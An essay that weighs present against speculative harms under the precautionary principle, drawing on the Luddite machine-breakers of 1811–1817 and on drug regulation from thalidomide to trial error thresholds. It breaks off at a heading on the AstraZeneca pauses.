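# Is it Luddism to accept present risks in order to avoid uncertain future harms from technology?

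## What precautionary principles say and what the critics call Luddism

Under a precautionary principle, a serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur. Since the 1980s governments have written such principles into agreements on the North Sea, biodiversity and the climate, and people who want a new technology slowed or stopped often cite them. Critics reply that holding a technology back also causes deaths. The harsher critics accuse their opponents of Luddism, a term that comes from the English machine-breakers of the 1810s. It is now a reproach for hostility to new technology regardless of whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

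One medical decision illustrates most of the dispute. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year in some country, and a new treatment would save 900 of them. The treatment is a live, modified virus. A few virologists suspect that the virus could change after some years in its hosts and infect people who never took the treatment. Nobody has seen this happen with this virus or any like it. The health minister must decide whether to license the treatment.

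The 900 avoidable deaths are a present harm because they are happening now, at a measurable rate, and will continue for as long as the minister withholds the treatment. The outbreak is a speculative harm, meaning a possible future harm that has never been observed, so there are no cases from which to estimate its frequency. A harm can be uncertain without being speculative. If trials had shown liver failure in one patient in 5,000, no patient would know whether he would be the one, but the minister would know the rate.

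The minister could withhold a treatment that was in fact harmless (a false alarm) or license one that later causes an outbreak (a missed hazard). An outbreak would be widely reported, but a false alarm might never be discovered, because nobody would find out that the virus was harmless without releasing it.

### The texts

The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the precautionary principle to West Germany in the 1970s, where politicians were planning a response to acid rain and North Sea pollution. Its German name, *Vorsorgeprinzip*, comes from *Vorsorge*, which means provision made in advance. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states included the idea in an international declaration, agreeing that controls on the most dangerous substances might be necessary "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely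 clear scientific evidence".

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the most often quoted wording of the precautionary principle. Under it, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective protective measures. States are to apply the principle according to their capabilities, and a government may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

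In January 1998 a group of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. Their statement, published in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers human health as well as the environment. It does not mention cost or require the threat to be serious or irreversible. It also holds that precautionary measures "should be taken", whereas Rio had only forbidden a certain kind of delay. The group placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", and asked for an open process that examines every alternative, including no action.

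The European Commission's communication of February 2000 gives officials practical guidance on applying the precautionary principle. The European treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but the Commission extended it to human, animal and plant health, wherever a scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern". Measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones. Officials must examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, and review the measures when new data arrive. As written, the European rule is much closer to Rio than to Wingspread. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union relied on the principle when it upheld restrictions on several pesticides, and held that protecting health and the environment takes precedence over economic interests.

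Commentators sort these texts into weak and strong versions, though they draw the line in different places. In a weak version, such as the standard example, Rio, lack of certainty is no reason to postpone action. In a strong version, the activity must stop, or must not begin, until its proponent shows that it is safe. Wingspread usually counts as strong, but its signatories did not settle how much proof the proponent owes. Others did, including the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a United States Senate committee in 2002 that a risky activity must wait "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur" (quoted in Kaivanto). Read literally, this requires complete certainty, a higher standard than criminal courts apply.

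Few defenders of the principle demand absolute proof of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats that demand as a misreading. On its account, the proponent has to demonstrate safety up to some threshold, where formerly an opponent had to demonstrate harm up to some threshold. How restrictive the principle is then depends almost entirely on the threshold, and the minister's case shows why that is hard to set. If the feared change in the virus takes twenty years, the manufacturer can rule it out by observation only after people have carried the virus for twenty years, and a strict reading forbids letting them carry it.

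Critics argue that the weak version of the principle is true but trivial, since no reasonable person waits for complete certainty, and that the strong version is incoherent, since precautions carry risks of their own and the rule then forbids what it recommends. Daniel Steel describes this dilemma in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* and tries to answer it. The charge of triviality is less damaging than it looks, because governments sometimes break even obvious rules. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos causes lung disease, and by the time they had it, much of the damage was done.

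### Threat, evidence and remedy

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in wording but share a common form. The economist Alan Randall, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes it with three blanks: given evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Steel calls the same parts a tripod of harm condition, knowledge condition and recommended precaution. Someone who supports "the precautionary principle" without filling in the blanks has not yet taken a position on any particular technology.

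One version of the precautionary principle, which Steel gives as an illustration, bans any activity that might lead to irreversible harm. Under this rule the minister must withhold the treatment, because the outbreak is possible and death is irreversible. If the rule instead required some experimental sign of danger, such as a laboratory culture in which the virus has begun to change, the minister could license the treatment, because no such culture exists. If the rule kept the low standard of evidence but applied only to harms larger than that of the disease itself, a suspected outbreak of a few dozen cases would no longer trigger it, while one of 50,000 deaths still would. The rule could also keep both original conditions but replace the ban with a limited licence. The minister would then allow the treatment in a single hospital, test the patients' families every month and widen the licence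 each year that the tests stayed clean.

Randall wants a remedy to protect people and also to produce evidence about the threat. In the last variant, the hospital does both, whereas a ban would leave the minister no better informed in ten years than today. A laboratory programme alongside the ban would help, but more people would die in the meantime. Steel also requires proportionality, which means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it, and that among the precautions that pass this test, the cheaper one is preferable.

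### Rules for action, belief and procedure

Some people who invoke precaution want a rule for action, while others want a rule for belief, or at least for what a regulator should assume. The German philosopher Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. John Harris and Søren Holm objected that anyone who systematically discounts the evidence on one side will end up with a distorted picture of the world. The usual reply is that this matters for research, which aims at truth, but that regulation aims to avoid harm. In a modest example of regulatory caution, toxicologists set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. They use this figure as a margin until they know more, not because they believe people are 100 times more sensitive than rats.

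A procedural rule specifies who must show what, and to whom, but leaves the decision open. The Wingspread Statement's clause on the burden of proof is one such rule. It affects how much anyone learns, because a company has a motive to run tests if it must demonstrate safety, and a motive not to if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

Two rules for action dominate the literature, expected value and maximin. A minister who follows expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the best total. A minister who follows maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The table gives deaths over ten years, assuming that an outbreak would kill 50,000 people and, for the last column, that its probability is 1 per cent.

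| Choice | Virus stays harmless | Virus spreads | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | 1,000 | 51,000 | 1,500 |
| Withhold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Expected value favours the licence by a wide margin, and would still favour it at any outbreak probability below 18 per cent. Maximin favours withholding it, because 10,000 deaths are fewer than 51,000, and would do so even if the chance of an outbreak were one in a billion. But expected value does not always favour new technology. If the outbreak would kill five million, the break-even probability falls to 0.18 per cent, and a minister who uses expected value may also withhold the licence. Because the harm is speculative, nobody can say with any confidence whether its probability is 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or far less.

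Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even when the second has a 99 per cent chance of yielding 15. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to special conditions: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the threat is realistic, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum. The minister's case fails the last condition, because nobody cares little about 900 lives a year. Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, the choice is easy and most rules give the same answer, so the restricted rule gives little help in the hard cases.

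Christian Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, treats the ethical problem as a trade-off. Imposing a risk that nobody has shown to be acceptable has a moral downside, and so does precaution, since every measure against a risk brings burdens and risks of its own. A defensible principle has to specify how much we should sacrifice for precaution. This is a more useful way to argue with the minister than the slogan "better safe than sorry", because both sides have to state what their position would sacrifice.

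### The rival principles

Opponents of precaution have written their own principles. Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits), proposed the proactionary principle. It begins, "People's freedom to innovate technologically is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity." More wants anyone who proposes a restriction to assess the risk using the available science rather than popular perception, to count the losses the restriction would cause, including missed opportunities, and to keep measures proportionate. Much of this would fit in the Commission's communication, but More differs from Wingspread by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict.

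Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, popularized "permissionless innovation". In the passage that Kaivanto quotes, Thierer argues that experiments with new technologies and business models should "generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and that society can deal with problems later, if any develop. The minister would hesitate over the last part, because an outbreak is not a problem to leave until later.

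The "innovation principle" came from industry. Since 2013 the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, a group of companies, has asked that whenever European institutions consider a new rule, "the impact on innovation should be fully assessed and addressed". This may mean only that officials must count the benefits a rule would prevent, but "addressed" could also mean that no rule may hamper innovation. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, came close to the second reading in 2019, when they wrote that speculative concerns "should not hold back concrete benefits" of artificial intelligence.

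Can a government follow the precautionary and innovation principles together when it regulates AI? Kaivanto argues that it can if it adopts both in their weak forms. The strong forms conflict because each treats one kind of loss as beyond any trade-off, which amounts to giving it an infinite cost. In the weak forms all costs are finite, and a regulator can compare them with signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when noisy evidence justifies an alarm. The regulator should intervene when the evidence is more likely under "harmful" than under "harmless" by at least this factor:

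(probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (extra cost of a false alarm ÷ extra cost of a missed hazard)

With the minister's figures, a false alarm leads to 9,000 extra deaths and a missed hazard to 41,000, so the factor is 99 × 9,000 ÷ 41,000, or about 22. If the available tests are too crude to produce evidence that strong, waiting for them is pointless and the minister should license at once. Kaivanto calls this the green light and identifies it with the weak innovation principle. With a feared toll of five million, the factor drops to about 0.18, and crude tests could never justify the licence. This is a red light, which is the weak precautionary principle. Better tests open up an amber range between the two, in which the regulator waits and monitors. Regulatory sandboxes, which are small, time-limited trials supervised by a regulator, keep a product in that range by capping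 the damage it can do.

The result is real but narrower than it sounds. It reconciles the two principles by turning both into instructions to count both errors, which More or the Commission could accept without giving up much. Kaivanto also concedes that interest groups will contest every number in the formula, and that people who have lost all trust in the science will split into a red camp and a green one over small differences in perceived cost. The method is even more limited for AI, the technology people now quarrel over most. Foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents, have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can list the costs the method requires, and Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes built on this reasoning do not suit them.

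We also can't tell the minister's attitude from the decision alone. A minister might withhold the treatment out of dislike for all new medicine, or might be glad to license it but withhold it after reading the virologists and putting the chance of an outbreak at 20 per cent. Either way, 900 people a year die of a disease that the treatment could have stopped. When does accepting a present harm for fear of a future one count as Luddism?

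## The Luddites of 1811 to 1817 and how their name became a reproach

The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the English Midlands and North, who broke machines between March 1811 and April 1817 to protect their wages and trades. They signed letters as Ned Ludd, an apprentice knitter near Leicester who had supposedly smashed his master's frame with a hammer. Historians doubt that Ludd existed. The Luddites faced a different choice from the minister's, and critics now use their name for several different accusations.

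### The attacks

Nottinghamshire's framework knitters, or stockingers, made stockings on hand-worked frames in cottages and small workshops. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes how some of them broke into shops in February 1811 and pulled the jack wires out of the wide frames, which disabled the machines without destroying them. On 11 March, after a peaceful gathering in Nottingham, attackers smashed wide frames in the nearby village of Arnold and used the name Ludd. Raids followed almost every night for several weeks, and nobody was caught. The raids resumed in November, after a bad harvest. In December the knitters negotiated with their employers, the hosiers, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, for a return to earlier wages and frame rents. The talks failed, and the attacks went on through the winter in Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire.

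Parliament responded with the Frame Breaking Act, which became law on 20 March 1812 and made frame-breaking punishable by death. It had already made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1727, with little effect. The government also sent 12,000 troops. The historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) points out in *The machine breakers* that this was a larger force than Wellington took to the Peninsula in 1808.

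In Yorkshire most of the Luddites were croppers, who finished woollen cloth by cutting the nap with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. Two machines threatened their trade. The gig mill, prohibited by law since the reign of Edward VI, raised the nap, and the shearing frame cut it, which required less skill than hand shearing but left a poorer finish. From January 1812 the croppers attacked workshops and mills that used the frames. After a failed attack on Rawfolds Mill that spring, George Mellor and other Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The authorities executed Mellor and others at York in January 1813, when the Yorkshire movement was nearly over.

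Lancashire's steam-powered looms stood in large factories, so attacking them took a large crowd, which often formed during food riots. In April 1812 Luddites set fire to a mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton. The Lancashire movement weakened later that year, after a court at Lancaster acquitted dozens of the accused and the Crown offered pardons to men who swore loyalty. Frame-breaking returned to the Midlands in 1814 and 1816.

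Binfield argues that machinery was not the movement's main cause, because the attacks stopped while the machines remained. They stopped after the government lifted its wartime restrictions on trade, food became cheaper and some employers made concessions on wages. The timing is some evidence for this, but the government was also using spies and soldiers, so we can't tell how many Luddites stopped because life had improved and how many because they were afraid.

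### What the Luddites objected to

The stocking frame was more than two hundred years old in 1811, and the stockingers earned their living on it. They objected to hosiers using wide frames to knit large pieces of fabric, which were then cut up and sewn into stockings. A proper stocking came off the frame in one piece. The "cut-ups" were cheap and shoddy, and the stockingers thought they were ruining the trade's reputation. They also objected to "colts", workers who had not finished a seven-year apprenticeship. The law already required one, and the machine-breakers wanted employers to obey it.

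They had few legal ways to press the demand. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* notes that Parliament had repealed many of the old rules on wages, apprenticeship and machinery, and had banned trade unions in 1799. The workers turned instead to what Hobsbawm calls "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters who worked in scattered cottages, with no strike fund, could not easily stop others from taking their places during a strike, but nobody could work a broken frame. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that knitters could hurt one local firm by an ordinary strike because most of its men owned their frames. Most other firms controlled their workers by renting frames to them, and he thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective weapon against those firms. Hobsbawm concludes that the great Midland attacks of 1811 and 1812 were not aimed at new machinery.

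The Luddites' own writings mostly fit this account. In 1812 the framework knitters published a declaration in the *Nottingham Review* "by order of King Ludd", a signature that made a wage dispute look like the work of an army. In "General Ludd's Triumph", a ballad that survives in the Home Office papers, the general is angry only at wide frames and at employers who cut the old prices.

The croppers fit it less well, because they did want to be rid of a labour-saving machine. Hobsbawm replies that even this hostility was selective. Lancashire rioters in 1778–80 spared spinning jennies of up to 24 spindles, which a family could work at home, and destroyed the larger ones that only a factory could use. Coal miners rioted often, but they accepted shot-firing, the use of explosives to loosen coal, because it left the hewer's position unchanged. Hobsbawm wrote to defend the early labour movement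 and had a motive to find strategy in its riots, but a blind hatred of machines would hardly explain why the Lancashire rioters spared the smaller jennies.

### Whether they were right about their prospects

E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, wanted to rescue the Luddite cropper and the handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He accepted that their hostility to industry may have been backward-looking, but argued that their aspirations "were valid in terms of their own experience". We can test part of this claim against wage records.

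The best figures are for cotton handloom weavers, whose trade was at the centre of the Lancashire attacks. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that a weaver's average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while cotton factory workers' wages stayed at about 120. The weavers' real income fell by more than half. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers petitioning for help had some reason to exaggerate, but unsympathetic witnesses gave similar accounts.

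Power looms can't have caused much of the early fall in weavers' pay. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 of them and 212,000 handloom weavers, or nearly ninety weavers for each machine. Pay fell early on because war had closed markets and because weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade. By 1820 there were 14,150 power looms, and by 1833 at least 100,000. The men who attacked power looms in 1812 were right about what the machine would do to their trade, although most of the damage came later.

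The Luddites were right, although the best precedent available suggested otherwise. Lancashire workers had rioted against spinning machinery in 1779, but cheap yarn then created a boom in weaving, which employed the displaced spinners. Many economists concluded that machinery would always have this effect. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which he encountered as a member of a parliamentary committee on poor relief, probably helped persuade him.

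The evidence is more disputed for the working population as a whole. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent and did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830. In his model, new techniques raised the return on capital, profits took a growing share of national income, and the owners of capital invested part of those profits. Once enough capital had built up, around the middle of the century, wages began to keep pace with output. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage rose by 123 per cent and output per worker by 90 per cent.

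Gregory Clark, the most prominent optimist, puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 per cent, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35 per cent. Allen rejects Clark's series, and Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's. But Crafts calculates that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, and that the wage series Allen actually used gives a rise in real wages of 18 per cent, which cuts the gap between the two from 34 percentage points to 21.

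Crafts also denies that labour's share of national income fell. Allen estimates that it dropped from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60 per cent. They differ because Crafts calculates the share using wages adjusted for the prices of what Britain produced, while Allen used the prices of what workers bought. Cotton cloth and other manufactures were becoming much cheaper, so a wage could keep up with the value of a worker's product and still buy little more bread. Crafts adds that population was growing so fast that, on earlier patterns, real wages should have fallen by about a quarter. In his view, workers did badly mainly because productivity grew slowly, which left little extra income for the rich to take.

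This matters a good deal for deciding who gained from the industrial revolution, but less for judging the Luddites. Neither Allen nor Crafts finds much improvement in ordinary living standards before 1830, and a rise in the national average would not make up for what happened to the weavers. A weaver who was thirty in 1812 would have been almost seventy by the time wages were rising in line with output. His grandchildren did gain, and a judgement on the Luddites has to count them and everyone who bought cheaper cloth. Thompson argued only that later success should not be the sole test.

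### How the name became an insult and a badge

The insult is nearly as old as the movement. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote the Luddite history *Blood in the Machine* (2023), says in NPR's *Get with the times* (2026) that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as misguided vandals from the start, and that business interests soon found the label useful. Over time the word lost its connection with textiles. In his 1959 Cambridge lecture *The Two Cultures*, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", meaning that they had never tried to understand the industrial revolution, let alone accept it. No machine threatened their work, so by then the word described an attitude. People now also apply it to forecasts, as the investor David Friedberg did recently when he dismissed the prediction that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea".

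Some critics of technology took up the name with pride. *Who Killed Ned Ludd?*, published by the radical American magazine *Fifth Estate*, argues that the machine-breakers posed a deep challenge to industrial capitalism and that both left and right suppressed their history. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published a neo-Luddite manifesto in which she denied being against technology but called for dismantling whole fields of it, including nuclear technology, genetic engineering and computers. Kirkpatrick Sale's *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), as Binfield notes, reinterpreted Luddism as a general resistance to technology. The stockingers would not have recognized this programme as their own. It owes more to worry about what technologies may do to health and nature, which also gave rise to the precautionary principle.

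Merchant, who calls himself a Luddite, uses the word in a sense closer to that of 1811. "The real Luddites are anti-technology being used to exploit people," he told NPR. Luddite clubs, in which students give up their smartphones, are spreading on American campuses, and in June 2026 anonymous activists in New York began the Summer of Ludd, a series of events without social media. Salon's *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* (2026) argues for taking the name back, but Friedberg's remark shows that it is still a reproach. Binfield thinks that both those who use the name as an insult and those who appropriate it are mistaken, because the Luddites' demands were specific to their trades and time.

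### Three meanings of the charge

The stockingers were already losing money to wide frames and colts, and they wanted the losses to stop. A minister who withholds the new treatment lets a present harm continue in order to prevent a speculative one. The Luddites most resemble the patients in that story. They also risked hanging for what they did, whereas the minister's caution harms other people.

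The contrast is weaker for the croppers and the Lancashire weavers, who attacked machines whose worst effects were still to come. But their fear was not speculative in the way the virologists' is, because a cropper could watch a shearing frame do his job.

People who call the minister a Luddite may mean that he is hostile to technology as such. This is the usual dictionary sense, though it fits the historical Luddites badly. It would fit the minister if no evidence could persuade him, and a critic can check this by asking him what test result would get the treatment licensed. If he names an achievable one, he is not a Luddite in this sense.

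Or they may mean that he is defending a threatened livelihood, as the Luddites certainly were. The minister has no income at stake, but the doctors who run clinics for the old disease do, and they might lobby him. Their interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it does not make the claims false. The weavers had an interest too, and they were right about the power loom. Losing a livelihood is not a trivial harm, but the government could compensate the doctors and still license the treatment.

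The charge that bears most directly on precaution is that the minister is refusing a net benefit because he is attached to the existing order. A critic who makes it has to show both that the benefit is larger than the risk and that attachment explains the refusal. Suppose the minister puts the chance of an outbreak at 20 per cent. On the figures used earlier, he then expects 11,000 deaths over ten years if he licenses the treatment and 10,000 if he does not. His estimate may be badly wrong, but he is not refusing what he believes to be a benefit. If he accepts that the chance is 1 per cent and still refuses, he may be following maximin, which does not depend on attachment to the existing order. Better evidence of attachment would be that he tolerates the same chance of the same outbreak from a treatment already in use, a pattern psychologists call status quo bias.

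## Medicines: thalidomide, slow approvals and the vaccine pauses of 2021

Officials face a version of the minister's choice whenever a company asks to sell a new medicine. The best-known refusal came from Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. One of her first assignments was to review Richardson-Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe also prescribed for morning sickness.

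### Thalidomide

At the time, a drug went on sale automatically in the United States unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Kelsey rejected thalidomide because the application contained few reports, most of them doctors' testimonials. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, picked out a claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose and said this was true of no other substance, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

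The company sent more studies, and Kelsey rejected those too. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in the hands and feet of long-term users. She thought this was a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The Independent reports that the company asked for approval six times. In November 1961 the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* reported a link between thalidomide and deformities in children, and the drug was off the market within ten days.

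The usual estimate, repeated by A Mighty Girl, is that thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 infants abroad, but this is a round figure rather than a careful count. The United States was also affected, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. The political scientist David Seidman reports in *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* (1977) that 1,200 American doctors received over 2.5 million "experimental" tablets and gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

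When Kelsey first refused, nobody had publicly connected thalidomide with birth defects, so they were still a speculative harm. To refuse, she needed only to notice that the company had not shown its drug to be safe. Patients also lost little by her refusal, since they could take other sedatives. This comes close to Gardiner's last condition for maximin, that the people deciding care little about the gain they give up. An FDA lawyer told Seidman, "If thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today." In 2006 the FDA did approve thalidomide for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent its use in pregnancy.

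### The drug lag

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. A company now had to prove that its drug was effective as well as safe, the FDA no longer had to meet a deadline, and officials could change or stop a clinical trial. The thalidomide episode is good evidence for regulating trials, since the American victims had received the drug through trials that hardly anyone supervised. It is weaker evidence for the effectiveness rule, because Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market without it.

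The new requirements were expensive. Seidman reports that the company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug in 1958 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for an anaesthetic in 1968. Critics began to complain of a "drug lag", meaning that Americans got new medicines later than people in other countries or not at all.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) by counting drugs based on a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To see how much of the fall came from the amendments, he fitted a model to the earlier years, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already on sale. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, so he attributed the whole fall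 to the amendments. A comparison with Britain also suggested that the amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

Peltzman argued that most of the drugs lost because of the law would have been useful. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, they should have prescribed fewer as they gained experience, but he found that demand four years after a launch was much the same as at the start. In Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through the loss of new drugs and information and another $50 million through weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

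At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the decline had begun before 1962. That was true, but Peltzman's model already accounted for it. They also said that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman later answered that "important" was a subjective label, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, made a more damaging point. He cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought it should almost never be used. If doctors do not learn from experience, steady demand is no evidence that a drug works, and Peltzman's estimate of waste is too low.

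Nelson also challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that the British had and Americans lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which suited some patients with asthma who could not take the American alternative. But practolol turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975.

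William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain one by one and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. The FDA took him more seriously than Peltzman. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, which its own staff blamed on a single suspicious official, and in 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier denials of a lag. The evidence for a lag is good, at least for heart drugs, but Peltzman's dollar totals depend heavily on how well doctors judge what they prescribe.

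Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 article. In more speculative work, he suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher chance of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner. An FDA witness answered that he could not put a price on a human life or on a baby's missing limbs. That is a fair objection to using dollars, but the trade-off remains because patients also die waiting for good drugs.

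### The two errors and who gets the blame

Kelsey kept a hazard from being missed. Peltzman and Wardell worried mostly about false alarms and about useful drugs that companies never developed because approval cost too much.

Statisticians use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", but which mistake each term describes depends on what researchers assume at the start. Researchers running a drug trial assume that the drug does not work, so a false positive is an ineffective drug that passes. When researchers test a chemical for environmental harm, they assume it is harmless, so a false positive is a harmless chemical that fails.

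| Statistical term | Drug trial | Environmental study |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (type I error) | Missed hazard | False alarm |
| False negative (type II error) | False alarm | Missed hazard |

Regulators have more reason to fear approving a harmful drug than delaying a useful one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that Congress had held more hearings on drugs the agency should not have approved than his staff could count, but that they could not find one on a failure to approve a drug. The mother of a baby injured by thalidomide could discover the cause and testify, but the widow of a man who died of a heart attack in 1970 had no way to know that an unapproved drug would have saved him. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for refusing to approve thalidomide, but an official would probably not receive one for approving a heart drug two years sooner.

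Regulators also face pressure to approve drugs. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry's pressure on the FDA was a thousand times stronger than that of consumer groups. But companies push for drugs they expect to sell, so Schmidt's argument applies best to medicines for rare diseases, which have few patients and small profits.

### Setting the standard of proof by the disease

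If refusing thalidomide was reasonable partly because it was only a sedative, then officials should ask for less proof when the disease is worse. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless drug by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* that, to minimize expected harm to patients, this limit should be 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

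Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) give the derivation in a working paper with the same title. They assume that a new drug is equally likely to have a small benefit or to be useless and have side effects. They rate the harm per patient of each error on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death).

They measure the harm of rejecting a good drug by the severity of the disease it would have treated. To calculate severity, they add a year's deaths to the years that patients lived with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition was, and divide the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They measure the harm of approving a bad drug by applying the same method to the adverse effects of medical treatment in general, which gives 0.07.

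A trial produces a score, which is the average difference between treated and untreated patients divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference varies by chance. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a good drug scores some higher number, s, which grows with the size of the trial. Officials should approve any drug that scores above this pass mark:

s ÷ 2 − ln(r) ÷ s

Here r is the harm from rejecting a good drug divided by the harm from approving a bad one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the two errors are equally harmful, r is 1, the second term disappears, and the pass mark is halfway between the average scores of a useless drug and a good one. A deadlier disease raises r, which lowers the pass mark.

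For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10. With 1,027 patients in each group, s is 2.83 and the pass mark is about 0.6, which a useless drug would exceed by luck in roughly 28 per cent of trials. For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7. With 2,414 patients in each group, s is 4.34 and the pass mark is about 2.25, which a useless drug would exceed in 1.2 per cent of trials. The calculation also gives the size of the trial. A larger trial makes both errors rarer, but it delays a good drug and exposes more volunteers to a bad one.

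The general conclusion that one standard cannot suit every disease is convincing, but the figure of 28 per cent is much less so. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have been a cure, although their good drug has only a small effect. If it removed a tenth of the harm from pancreatic cancer, the harm of rejecting it would be about 0.07 per patient, the same as that of approving a bad drug. Their figure for a viral pneumonia, the one disease they list with that severity and a similarly small number of patients, is 4.5 per cent.

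The result also depends on how promising officials think the drug is before the trial. If they put its chance of working at 60 per cent instead of 50, the tolerable error for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) raises the possibility that companies might respond to an easier test by submitting worse drugs. Officials would then have to lower their starting estimate. The FDA has meanwhile become more open to Bayesian methods, which combine such estimates with trial data. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency asks for stricter checks of a trial's design in return for this flexibility in its 2026 draft guidance.

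None of this would have helped much with thalidomide. The cost of 0.07 is an average for known kinds of harm, and a sedative trial without pregnant volunteers can't reveal birth defects, no matter how many people take part.

### The AstraZeneca pauses

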